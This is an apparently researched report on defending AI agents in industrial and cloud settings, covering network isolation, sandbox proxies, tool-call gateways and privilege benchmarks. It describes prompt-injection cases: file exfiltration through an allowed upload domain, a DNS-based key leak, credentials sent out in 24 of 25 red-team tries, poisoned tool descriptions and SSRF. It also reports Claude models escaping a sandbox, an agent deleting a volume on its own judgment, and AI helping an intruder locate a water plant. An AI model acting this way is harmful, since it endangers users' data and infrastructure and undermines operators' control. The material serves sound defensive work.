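PLCBench starts after the attacker has reached the controller, while a case from Mexico concerns the earlier stage. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area, one of several government bodies hit in the same campaign. The industrial security company Dragos examined 350 traces of the attack, most of them malicious scripts generated by AI. It concluded that Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models handled analysis, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical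 Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4.1 was used to analyse and summarise stolen material and said it had banned the accounts.

WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes an attacker who had no earlier aim of targeting operational technology (OT). Claude, which the attacker was using, identified a system connected to the plant as a potentially critical target and looked for a way to reach it from the office network. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone had compromised the operational systems, nor any new industrial attack techniques. The case shows that AI can help an intruder notice a plant they were not looking for, which makes an overlooked connection between the office and the plant more dangerous.

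On 19 August 2026, five US agencies, including CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency, warned of AI-assisted attacks on Siemens S7 controllers at critical infrastructure sites across the country. The Siemens PLC in PLCBench belongs to the same series. SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* lists water, energy, chemicals and food among the sectors most at risk. The agencies said AI-generated scripts were "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build working tools, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*. This describes people using AI to write software, not an agent commanding a PLC by itself. The agencies advised isolating PLCs from the internet and installing updates promptly.

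In July 2026, attackers hit the operational technology of 30 community water systems in Minnesota. TechRadar does not attribute the attack to AI, but mentions signs of Iranian involvement. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, likewise reports that groups linked to Iran are suspected of the wider series of attacks on US water systems.

Kaspersky's researchers describe many attempted attacks on industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security argues that most attackers don't understand the machinery. Sending a command to a controller is easy, but choosing one that will wreck a refrigeration system takes engineering knowledge. PLCBench suggests that attackers' lack of this knowledge is becoming less of a protection. Its agents worked out part of what they needed to know by making small changes and watching the response, although a simulated tank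 is much easier to learn than a refinery.

### Errors without an attacker

Suppose a waterworks operator asks an agent for the level in a tank whose sensor has stopped reporting. The agent might invent a believable number instead of saying that the data is missing, and an operator who trusts it could leave a pump running until the tank overflows. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn about such invented data and advise plants to train staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. They also say that developers usually build randomness into a language model's output, so the same input does not always produce the same response. A correct answer in a test is therefore weaker evidence that later answers will be correct than it would be for a conventional controller.

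AI agents are also slow compared with industrial control loops. The 240 PLCBench runs took 118 hours in total, with at most 100 actions each, so the average action took at least about 18 seconds. That figure includes time spent watching the process, so it overstates how slowly the models respond. Still, an agent working at anything near that pace could not replace a control loop that completes a cycle in milliseconds. It could disturb one, though, because a single wrong set point takes effect at the PLC's own speed.

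The agencies also warn that when an AI system directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. False alarms increase this risk by distracting operators, and long reliance on the system increases it because staff may lose the skills to run the equipment by hand. At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev read the agent's proposal and had time to object, but still approved it. A plant operator judging a proposed command while a tank is filling may have much less time.

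These concerns led the nine agencies to state in December 2025 that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT. Their main reason is that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, though they don't give a measured error rate. The case for caution is that the harm could be severe and there is no good evidence that errors are rare enough.

The agencies do not rule out AI elsewhere in a plant, but they advise limiting its active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and keeping a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. In their example, a maintenance system has read-only access to plant data and recommends when to take equipment out of service. Engineers can then put each recommendation through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes, so that a person decides whether to stop the equipment.

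## How does network isolation limit where an agent can connect?

Network isolation limits which connections an agent can open, whatever passwords or tokens it has found. It would have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, because the token that the agent found would have been useless without a connection to Railway's management API. Many PLCs accept commands from any computer that can reach them, so an agent should run on a computer with no route to them.

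### A closed environment with one exit

An isolated agent runs in an environment with no route to the outside, and its only exit is a proxy, a program that opens connections on behalf of other programs. Claude Code has an optional sandbox that works this way for the commands the agent runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, a command that downloads a software package goes through these steps:

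1. The operating system starts the command without a direct route to the network. On Linux, the command gets a private network that has no link to the real one. On macOS, the system blocks connections to anything except the proxy.
2. The command sends its request to the proxy, which runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy looks for the requested hostname, such as `pypi.org`, on the allowlist.
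4. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up its numeric IP address and connects. If not, the proxy refuses the connection or waits for someone to approve it.

The allowlist can be enforced only if the sandbox has no network route that bypasses the proxy. Claude Code directs programs to the proxy through settings that they can ignore, and most database drivers do ignore them. On a machine with an ordinary route, such a driver would connect straight to the database and bypass the allowlist. Inside the sandbox, it cannot connect even if the database server is on the allowlist. A developer who needs the connection can exempt a script from the sandbox, but the script then runs with all of the developer's access. Anthropic warns that the agent can edit such a script if the script is in the working directory.

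Name lookups also need control because they can carry data. When a computer looks up a hostname, the request can reach a server run by the domain's owner. The `ping` attack on Claude Code leaked secret keys this way. In the current sandbox, `ping` cannot reach the network, and the proxy looks up a name only after finding it on the allowlist.

The proxy then checks the address it gets for the name, because whoever controls a domain can point it at any address, including one inside the victim's own systems. It blocks a name that leads only to the machine itself or to the cloud metadata endpoint, an internal address where a cloud server can fetch its own settings and often its credentials. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to any address an allowed name led to. The check does not cover requests for a numeric address or traffic that goes on through a corporate proxy, and it still lets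 an allowed name lead to a machine on the office network.

### Why rules name hosts instead of addresses

Traditional firewall rules list IP addresses. That works for a database server with a fixed address, but Podala Narasimha points out that external services change their addresses. If a rule lists only the model provider's current addresses, the agent could lose contact with the model when they change. An administrator could permit the cloud company's whole address range instead, but other customers rent servers in that range, and one of them could be an attacker. A rule that uses the service's hostname stays correct when the address changes.

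A proxy can apply such a rule directly, because the program gives it the name of the host to connect to. Kubernetes clusters can also apply the rule in the network itself. Cilium, a networking program for Kubernetes, monitors the agent's name lookups and allows connections to the addresses returned for permitted names. Because it still filters by address, it may not be able to distinguish between two sites that share an address.

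### A worked example in Kubernetes

Podala Narasimha gives a complete egress rule for an agent that helps run a Kubernetes cluster. The agent's pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs a program, starts with all inbound and outbound traffic blocked by default. The rule then makes three exceptions for outbound traffic.

| Destination | Port | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster's name service | 53 | Looking up addresses |
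| The gateway | 8080 | All tool calls |
| `bedrock-runtime.us-west-2.amazonaws.com` | 443 | The language model, hosted by AWS |

The agent's pod has no route to the Kubernetes API server, which carries out changes to the cluster. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials and make those changes. Code that the agent writes runs in a separate pod that usually has no external access. If a task needs the internet, Podala Narasimha's design sends the traffic through a proxy that inspects it and asks a person to approve it.

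Suppose this agent is investigating the slow checkout page. It can request logs from the gateway, but if it tries to connect to the production database, the network drops the connection because the database is not on the allowlist.

The exact hostname in the rule also matters. The rule names a single AWS host, and AWS offers its management functions under other hostnames. The wildcard `*.amazonaws.com` would have let the agent reach the API that Terraform used to delete the DataTalks.Club platform. A narrow rule would have blocked Terraform in that incident, but Grigorev wanted the agent to run Terraform, so he would have had to allow that connection or route it through a gateway.

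The example lets the agent look up any name, not only the names it needs. If the cluster's name service forwards lookups for outside names, as most do, the agent could still leak data as the `ping` attack did. An administrator can prevent this by restricting lookups to the permitted names.

The tool servers need egress rules as well. Otherwise the agent could get data out through the gateway by asking a tool server to send it to an outside site. Podala Narasimha describes an outside tool server that turns malicious months after an organisation approved it. Its pod is also under default deny, so it cannot send what it collects to an arbitrary host. He admits that default deny also breaks tools that fetch documentation from the web.

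The three large cloud companies support hostname rules to different degrees in their managed Kubernetes services.

| | Amazon EKS | Azure AKS | Google GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostname rules | Missing from the built-in network policy, so the customer adds Cilium or a compulsory proxy | A paid add-on that requires Cilium-based networking | A built-in rule type that requires Google's Dataplane V2 |
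| Documented limit | None given | Possible slowdown above about 1,000 requests a second per pod | 50 addresses per hostname |
| Private link to the model | PrivateLink | Private Endpoint | Private Service Connect |

A team moving its agent from Google to Amazon therefore cannot just copy its rules. On all three services, a private link gives the model endpoint a private address inside the customer's network, which the allowlist can include instead of a public one. Google also sells a perimeter control that limits where data can go even when the caller has valid credentials.

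### Network settings in coding agents

Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub publish detailed network settings for their coding agents.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, the allowlist is empty and Claude Code asks before connecting to a new host. That is weaker than default deny, because someone or something else can say yes. In one mode, a second model reviews the hosts. In another, which skips permission prompts, Claude Code lets commands connect to unlisted hosts without asking. An organisation that wants strict default deny has to set a strict allowlist. Two other defaults also need attention:

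- If the sandbox cannot start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it. A setting makes the program refuse to start instead.
- If the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside. The user normally has to approve, but an earlier rule that allows the command also approves the retry. Another setting turns these retries off.

Anthropic built the sandbox partly because approval prompts worked badly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users approved roughly 93% of prompts and paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the sandbox cut prompts by 84% in internal use, but this figure does not measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

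OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs cloud tasks in two phases, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The setup phase has network access and can use stored secrets to install what the task needs. The system then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access. By default, if the agent reads a file with hidden instructions, it has neither those secrets nor a network connection for sending data out.

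According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a user who enables access can choose an empty allowlist, a preset list or no restriction. The user can also limit requests to methods meant for reading. This blocks ordinary uploads, though a request to read a page can still carry data in its address. When Codex runs on the user's own computer, network access is off by default. Users who turn it on can use a separate OpenAI proxy with rules for each domain.

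By default, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has a firewall and a recommended allowlist, which covers sources of software packages and a few other services. GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced settings for adding hosts, disabling the recommended list or turning the firewall off. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request, the page where developers review the proposed code. The warning shows the blocked address and the command that made the request.

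| Product | Default | Ways to widen access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, sandbox on | No host allowed in advance; asks for each new one | Approve a host, or list it beforehand |
| Codex in the cloud | No internet while the agent works | Custom list, preset list or everything |
| Codex on the user's computer | No network for commands | Turn the network on, with or without domain rules |
| Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's own hosts and the recommended list | Add domains or web paths, or turn the firewall off |

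Preset allowlists are convenient, but they are written for downloading software, not for protecting a particular database. OpenAI's preset has about 70 entries, including `azure.com` and `google.com`. If an entry also covers subdomains, `azure.com` would let the agent reach `management.azure.com`, the address of Azure's management API. GitHub states that a domain added to its list covers subdomains. GitHub's list also accepts a full web address, which limits the agent to one path on one host. For an agent that works near production systems, a short list of exact hosts is safer than a preset.

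### Programs outside the boundary

A network rule limits only the programs that run behind it. Claude Code's sandbox covers the shell commands the agent runs, but its built-in web tool, local MCP servers and some helper programs run outside it. GitHub's firewall also does not apply to MCP servers or setup steps, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. An agent whose shell cannot reach a database might therefore still reach it through an MCP server on the same computer. Anthropic's remedy is to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine. Podala Narasimha's rule already applies to the agent's entire pod.

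Network isolation also depends on limiting which files an agent can change. If a sandboxed command can edit a program's settings or a script that runs at login, it can plant instructions that later run outside the sandbox with full network access. Claude Code therefore stops sandboxed commands from changing its own configuration and similar files, a protection that Amp lacked. Protecting files also requires network isolation, because a command that can read a key file could otherwise send it to an outside server.

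Anthropic tested what happens without these limits in a controlled exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also asked it to send the employee's AWS credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences had nothing unusual to detect because the request came from the user. It concludes that only limits on egress and file access hold in this situation. The exercise is less direct evidence that those limits hold than that model-level defences fail, because Anthropic does not report repeating the attempts with the limits in place.

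Containment can fail even without an attacker. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it had seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task.

Stronger isolation can also hide an agent's activity from security teams. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Companies that tested it found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

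### What the proxy can see in encrypted traffic

Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. A command in Claude Code's sandbox sends the proxy the name of the host to connect to, and the proxy forwards the encrypted data without decrypting it. The proxy can therefore identify the host as `github.com`, but it cannot detect whether the command is downloading a library or uploading a company's source code. GitHub offers finer rules based on URL paths, but a proxy that reads only hostnames could not apply them because the path is encrypted.

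Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data out. The proxy also relies on the hostname the command supplies, so code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts that are not on the list. For stronger protection, Anthropic advises organisations to run their own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic. Claude Code's own domain lists, approval prompts and checks on local addresses no longer apply to traffic sent to that proxy, so the organisation has to rebuild them there.

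Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic at the built-in proxy to protect credentials. Sandboxed commands see a placeholder instead of the real credential, and the proxy inserts the real one only in requests to hosts the user has chosen. A command that sends the placeholder to any other host therefore does not expose the credential. The setting does not add a filter on the content of requests.

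A proxy built for a single service can check much more. The web version of Claude Code sends all its git traffic through such a proxy, which is close to being a gateway. The proxy confirms that the agent is changing only the branch (the line of work) it was assigned, then adds the real GitHub credential, which never enters the sandbox.

### An approved domain that accepted uploads

A rule that checks only the destination can still let an agent send files to an attacker. Claude Cowork's allowlist included the domain of Anthropic's own API, because the product cannot work without it. Any account holder could also upload files through that domain, so hidden instructions in a document could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's account. The proxy let the files through because the domain was approved.

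The case was public by 14 January 2026, when Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, credited its discovery to the security company PromptArmor. It is sometimes dated to July 2026, when InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* reported it.

Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain gives the agent access to every function available there, so each function is a possible way out. It added a proxy that accepts requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the credential issued for that session, so the agent can't use someone else's account.

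Anthropic also noted that the failure was in the allowlist proxy it had written itself, not in widely used components such as the software that runs the virtual machine. This is one company's experience, but it is a reason to prefer established network software to a home-made filter. An administrator also needs to check whether each domain on a list accepts uploads and whether anyone can open an account there.

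### The model endpoint as an exit

An agent that uses a hosted model has to send its whole context to the provider at every step. If a log line in the context contains a customer's address, the provider receives it. The egress rule permits the transfer because the agent can't work without it. Podala Narasimha lists this disclosure among the remaining risks in his design. The organisation can rely on its contract with the provider and on rules about where the data is stored, but the network cannot separate the sensitive parts of the context from the rest.

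In Claude Code, traffic to the model bypasses the sandbox's allowlist because the sandbox applies to the commands the agent runs, and the program that contacts the model runs outside it. Even if a user allows no domains, Claude Code still sends Anthropic whatever the agent has read. Anthropic also cautions that any approach that allows outbound traffic can leak data the agent can read.

The most reliable protection is to keep sensitive data out of the context. In Podala Narasimha's design, the tool servers never return credentials, and they remove keys and personal details from logs before the agent sees them. An organisation could also keep the context in-house by running the model on its own servers, but it would then have to operate the model itself.

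### Internal services and harmful SQL

Egress rules also protect systems inside the organisation. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) built a test website called TicketOracle, where an AI assistant answers questions about concerts by fetching web addresses. The assistant could also reach internal administration pages that outsiders could not. An attacker who got the assistant to fetch one of those pages, a technique called server-side request forgery, could read private data or delete a user.

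Four direct attacks were tried ten times each on seven models. At least one attack worked against five of the models, and Llama 3.3 failed every time. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 never made the forbidden request.

The researchers then wrote an allowlist of web addresses into the assistant's instructions, which stopped all four direct attacks on every model. But when they planted a false update to the allowlist in a customer review, Llama 3.3 followed it in all ten trials. Without the allowlist, it had followed the planted text in six. The other models did not follow the false update. Whether planted text could override the allowlist therefore depended on the model.

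A network rule would apply the same list outside the model, where a false review cannot change it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend blocking access by default to internal addresses, cloud metadata endpoints and administrative services, though they did not test this defence. In their test, the administration pages ran on the same machine as the website, and a firewall at the edge of a machine does not filter traffic that stays inside the machine. So the program that makes the request has to block such addresses itself, as Claude Code's proxy does. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also advise that administration pages should require a login instead of accepting every request from the internal network.

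They give the network layer only "a smaller role" against harmful SQL. The network has to permit an application's connection to the database it uses. A query that reads one order and a command that deletes the whole table travel to the same server through the same port. A rule based on destination can't distinguish them, so only a check on the query or on the database account's rights can stop the deletion. At SaaStr, any network rule that let the app work would have let the deletion through, because both used the same connection.

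## How does a gateway decide which calls to let through?

A gateway receives the name of the operation and its arguments before anything runs, so it can distinguish a harmless call from a harmful one. A network rule cannot do this when both calls go to the same server.

### One call, step by step

Podala Narasimha follows a request from an agent that helps run a Kubernetes cluster. An alert reports rising errors in a shop's checkout service, and the agent reads the logs and asks to restart the service. A gateway would handle the request in nine steps, most of which come from his design:

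1. The gateway authenticates the agent and whoever the agent is working for. The agent has its own credential, and the person's identity arrives in a separate token. If an alert started the task, the alert carries the identity of a service instead.
2. The gateway looks for the operation on its allowlist. For an MCP tool, it matches the tool's name. For an ordinary web API, it matches the route and the method, because `GET /orders/17` reads an order and `DELETE /orders/17` removes it.
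3. It validates the arguments. Each one must be present, have the right type and fall within the permitted range.
4. It sends the policy engine both identities, the tool, the arguments and facts about the session. The policy engine returns allow, deny or ask-a-human.
5. A restart in production needs approval, so the gateway holds the call until the engineer on duty approves it.
6. The gateway exchanges the person's token for a narrower one and forwards the call to a tool server. The tool server has the credential for the cluster, which the agent never receives.
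7. The cluster checks the request against its own rules and restarts the service.
8. The result comes back through the gateway, which can limit its size and strip markup that attackers use to hide instructions.
9. The gateway logs the call and the decision under a number that links the alert, the approval and the change in the cluster. It also logs refused calls, since a burst of refusals may mean that an injection attack is under way.

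Injected text cannot make the agent reveal a credential it never had. The filter in step 8 gives much weaker protection because it removes only some injected instructions.

The decision comes down to one formula, in which every condition has to hold:

```
allow(call) = identity AND operation AND arguments AND context AND budget
```

| Condition | What has to be true | A call that fails it |
|---|---|---|
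| Identity | The gateway knows the agent, and both the agent and the requester have the right | A restart on behalf of someone in marketing |
| Operation | The tool or route is on the allowlist | A tool that nobody has approved |
| Arguments | Every value is valid and within its limits | Scaling a service to zero copies |
| Context | The environment, the session so far and any approval satisfy the rules | A production restart without approval |
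| Budget | The agent has calls, changes and spending left | The tenth restart of one service in an hour |

Earlier calls matter because two calls that are harmless separately can do harm together. An agent may have good reason to read customer records and to post on a public forum, but if it posts after reading, it could leak the records. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose rules can refer to earlier calls in the session as well as to the agent's identity, the arguments and the target address. The paper reports no measured results.

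The budget covers accidents in which an agent keeps repeating an action that is permissible by itself. Suppose checkout fails because of a fault in a database it depends on, and the agent keeps restarting checkout. Podala Narasimha therefore adds a circuit breaker, which blocks further changes and calls a person after repeated failed attempts to repair the same thing. He considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice, since they can happen without an attacker.

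### Scaling a service to zero

An agent that has to handle a rush of customers needs the scaling tool on its allowlist. This tool sets how many copies of a service, called replicas, Kubernetes runs. But a rule that checks only the tool's name would also let the agent ask for zero replicas and switch the service off.

Podala Narasimha gives a policy for this case in Rego, the language of a widely used policy engine called Open Policy Agent. In plain words, it amounts to:

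```
refuse   scaling to 0 replicas
refuse   any call outside the agent's own namespaces
allow    reading, inside those namespaces
allow    opening a pull request in an approved repository
ask      scaling, restarting and similar, in production
refuse   everything else
```

A namespace is a named section of the cluster. A refusal always overrides a permission. If the agent asks for five copies of checkout in production, a person decides whether to allow it. The policy engine refuses a request for zero copies without asking a person.

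The rule compares the argument with the number 0. In Rego, the text `"0"` is a different value, so the rule would not refuse a call containing it, and the call would go to a person for approval. If that person approved it, a tool server that converts text to numbers could switch the service off. The gateway should therefore check argument types before it consults the policy engine.

The policy's last line, as printed, also refuses scaling in a test environment, because no rule permits it. The author may not have intended this, since his table of permissions lets agents scale freely there. This is the safer way to fail, because somebody will notice that the agent cannot do its job.

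A gateway's rules apply only to calls that pass through it, so an agent that gets hold of a token could avoid them by contacting the cluster directly. To prevent this, Podala Narasimha puts a second rule in the Kubernetes API server, which carries out every change to the cluster. That rule stops agents' accounts from scaling a service to zero, deleting it, or changing the parts of the cluster that hold the control software and the agents themselves. If the API server cannot evaluate the rule, it rejects the request. Unlike the gateway, the API server doesn't receive the session's history, but an agent cannot go around it.

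Anyone who copies the second rule has to adapt it, because the printed version covers only accounts in the `agents` namespace. In the full design, the tool servers make the changes, and they run outside that namespace under their own accounts. The printed rule would therefore stop an agent with a stolen token but miss a bad request that the gateway had let through. In his description of the architecture, Podala Narasimha does specify that the rule should also match the tool servers.

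The gateway's check also has to sit where the agent cannot avoid it. In AgentGuard, a central server makes the decision, but a small client inside the agent's software enforces it. Installing the client takes about ten lines of code, which an agent that can edit that software might remove. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) offers either a proxy or a library. The proxy stands between the agent and its tools and needs no change to the agent, but it misses built-in tools that do not use it. The library covers those tools but runs inside the agent's software. If the gateway is the agent's only network route to the target, as in Podala Narasimha's design, a built-in tool that bypasses the gateway cannot reach the target.

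A single author developed the framework, and he reports no measurements of how many attacks it stops or how much it slows an agent down.

### Observe, propose and act

The framework divides tools into three tiers, depending on whether they observe, propose or act. Observing tools can only read data. Proposing tools prepare a change for someone to review, for instance as a pull request or a dry run, which reports what would change without changing it. Acting tools change the system directly, and the framework treats deletion more strictly than other changes.

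| | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person merges the change |
| Act | Automatic | People are told | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

Podala Narasimha wants every tool that makes changes to have an alternative that only proposes them. For example, instead of scaling the checkout service directly, the agent edits the file that sets how many copies should run and opens a pull request. After an engineer merges it, ordinary deployment software makes the change, and the team has a record of it and a way to reverse it.

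When a direct change needs approval, the reviewer sees who asked, the agent's reason, the call's exact arguments and a preview of the effect. Grigorev approved the deletion at DataTalks.Club without looking at such a preview.

Each approval covers one exact call. The gateway computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the tool's name and arguments that changes if any part of either changes. If the engineer approves restarting the checkout service and the agent then tries to restart the payment service, the hashes differ and the gateway refuses the call. Approvals also expire, so the agent cannot save one for later.

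### The requester's rights and the agent's rights

An agent with a powerful account can become a confused deputy, as Hardy's compiler did. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes an agent that handles purchasing, with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action runs under a trusted identity.

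The remedy is to give each call only the rights that the agent and the requester have in common:

```
rights(call) = rights(agent) ∩ rights(requester)
```

Suppose the agent may restart any service, but the engineer using it may restart only payment services. The gateway would let the agent restart only payment services for that engineer. The same rule applies to another of the agencies' examples, in which an employee outside the IT group asks an update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has the right to delete the logs but the employee does not, so the gateway would block the deletion.

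To apply this rule, the tool server needs to know who the person is and which agent is acting for them. Token exchange, a 2020 extension to OAuth (the standard behind most "log in with" buttons), provides for this. The gateway exchanges the person's token for a new one with fewer rights. Its `sub` field identifies the person and its `act` field identifies the agent. The tool server can then check the rights of both, and the log can record both.

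Kubernetes has an alternative called impersonation, in which an approved account makes a request in a person's name and the cluster applies that person's permissions. A rule that applies to agents by account name, like the second rule against zero replicas, would not cover such a request, so an administrator who uses impersonation has to write that rule differently.

MCP also builds on OAuth. The November 2025 revision of its specification leaves authorisation optional, but a server that supports it must accept only tokens issued for that server and must not pass a client's token on to another service. A gateway therefore needs a separate token for each service behind it, and token exchange can supply these. The rules establish who is calling and which server the token is for, but the gateway still needs its own policy to limit, for example, the number of replicas in a scaling request.

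Delegated authority has gaps. When an alert starts the task, there is no person whose rights could narrow the agent's. Podala Narasimha notes that there is also no standard yet for passing along the original person's identity when one agent hands work to another.

### Pinned tool descriptions

An MCP server sends the agent a description of each tool, which goes into the model's context, so whoever controls the server can put instructions there. Podala Narasimha describes a scenario in which an outside server turns malicious after it has been approved. Its new tool description tells the agent to read a secret and pass it as an argument the next time it uses the server's tool.

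The gateway can prevent this by pinning the description. It stores a hash of the text when someone approves the tool and blocks the server if the hash later changes. It also refuses to register a tool whose name could be confused with another's.

A pinned description does not guarantee that the tool behaves the same way, because the server can return hostile text in its results without changing the description. For tool servers that an organisation runs itself, Podala Narasimha also requires signed program files from an internal registry. MCP has no standard for signing descriptions or numbering their versions, so each gateway has to provide its own method.

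### The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026

CISA (2026) announced the agencies' guidance on 1 May. The agencies' five countries form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Much of their advice on privileges describes what a gateway would do:

- Give each agent its own identity and keys, keep a register of them, and refuse any agent or key that is not on it.
- Check identity and authorisation at a central point for every request.
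- Issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and let them expire when the job ends.
- Stop agents from changing their own privileges.
- Require a person's approval where mistakes are costly, such as system resets, network egress and the deletion of critical records.
- Hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

The agencies add that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. At PocketOS, the agent decided on its own that deleting a volume was safe.

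The agencies also warn about scope creep, the gradual build-up of access beyond what a job needs. Their examples are a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They advise organisations to start with restricted access, widen it in stages and take it back after failures.

The agencies suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy and having several agents approve actions of moderate risk. This advice is weaker, because if those agents read the same injected text, it might mislead all of them. For high-stakes actions, the agencies ask for a person's approval as well. The guidance contains recommendations and invented scenarios but no test results, so evidence that such limits work has to come from elsewhere.

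### How well privilege control works in tests

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) suggests that models cannot be trusted to limit themselves. Four models were tested in two agent designs, with 500 attacks per model in each design. On average, carefully written injections made the models misuse their tools in 90.55% of cases in one design and 79.05% in the other, where the agent made a plan first. The more capable models tended to be more vulnerable, apparently because they follow complex instructions better.

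Progent checks every call an agent makes to its tools against a policy. A language model writes the policy from the user's request, and ordinary software does the checking. Suppose a user asks the agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the language model proposes adding tools to read mail and post to Slack. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent cannot do so unless someone approves a wider policy.

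Progent automatically accepts a new policy only if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical statements can be true, checks this. Any other change needs approval, so the agent's rights cannot grow unnoticed, even if injected text manipulates the model that writes the policy.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which tool results contain injected instructions. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 1.0% when it was checking the calls. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The simulated user approved every request for wider rights, so the protection against unnoticed growth in those rights did not contribute to the reductions. The results show that the policy-writing model usually proposed sensible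 limits. When a person reviewed the policies, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), a rival team, got less favourable results in *NOMOS* when they reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using a smaller open model both as the agent and to write the policies. Progent cut attack success from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the agent completed only 62.5% of tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 79.2% without Progent. Twelve of the 16 attacks that still succeeded involved two requests to pay a bill. The user hadn't given the recipient's account number, so a policy based on the request could not specify the correct account.

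Yu and colleagues' system, NOMOS, turns an organisation's written policy into fixed rules before the agent starts work. One rule allows payments only to people whom the user named or had paid before. No attack on the banking tasks succeeded, and the agent completed 70.8% of tasks. The rule also blocked payment of a genuine bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill. The test had 16 tasks, so the difference in task completion between NOMOS and Progent could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues also have an interest in NOMOS doing well.

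*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) checks where each argument in a tool call came from. If the user asks the agent to pay the account in a particular bill, it accepts an account number from that bill and rejects one from any other document. This works as long as the attacker can't alter the bill. With one model on AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to 0%, and task completion fell by 2.0 percentage points.

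Gateways also matter when nobody is attacking. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports tests of a guard on simulated customer-service work, with the guard's rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The guard reduced the number of forbidden calls that changed something from at least 33 to zero.

| System and test | Harmful outcomes, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
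| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% of attacks | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Progent, banking tasks, rerun by Yu and colleagues | 46.5% → 5.6% of attacks | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS, same banking tasks | 46.5% → 0% of attacks | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| ToolFence, AgentDojo | 21.2% → 0% of attacks | Down 2.0 points |
| *LEANGUARD*, customer service | At least 33 → 0 forbidden calls | 72.7% → 70.9% |

The table cannot rank the systems because the models and tasks differ, but it does show that checking calls outside the model stops most of the attacks in these benchmarks, usually with a modest drop in completed work. It is less certain that this holds for a production database or a Kubernetes cluster, because the tests used neither. Podala Narasimha proposes a benchmark for clusters but has not built one.

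The way a gateway refuses a call also affects how much work agents get done. A refusal that gives a reason, such as "zero replicas is not permitted, the minimum is one", lets the agent try something acceptable. In *LEANGUARD*, agents completed 70.9% of tasks when the guard explained its refusals and 68.9% when it simply refused. *SecureClaw* (2026) found a larger effect, with gains of 16.0 and 26.7 percentage points on two sets of tasks and no increase in successful attacks.

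### Faulty rules

A gateway enforces the rules it is given, even faulty ones. Yu and colleagues asked a model to turn written policies into rules and found structural faults in 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. One clause required authenticating the customer before doing anything else. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools needed for authentication, so no conversation could proceed. Another rule would have required the customer's consent to check a flight's status.

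Simple automatic checks caught these faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments. Yu and colleagues also ran the finished rules against recordings of agents at work to find rules that would block legitimate calls. An organisation that writes its rules by hand could test them against its own logs in the same way before turning the gateway on.

### Permitted calls that do harm

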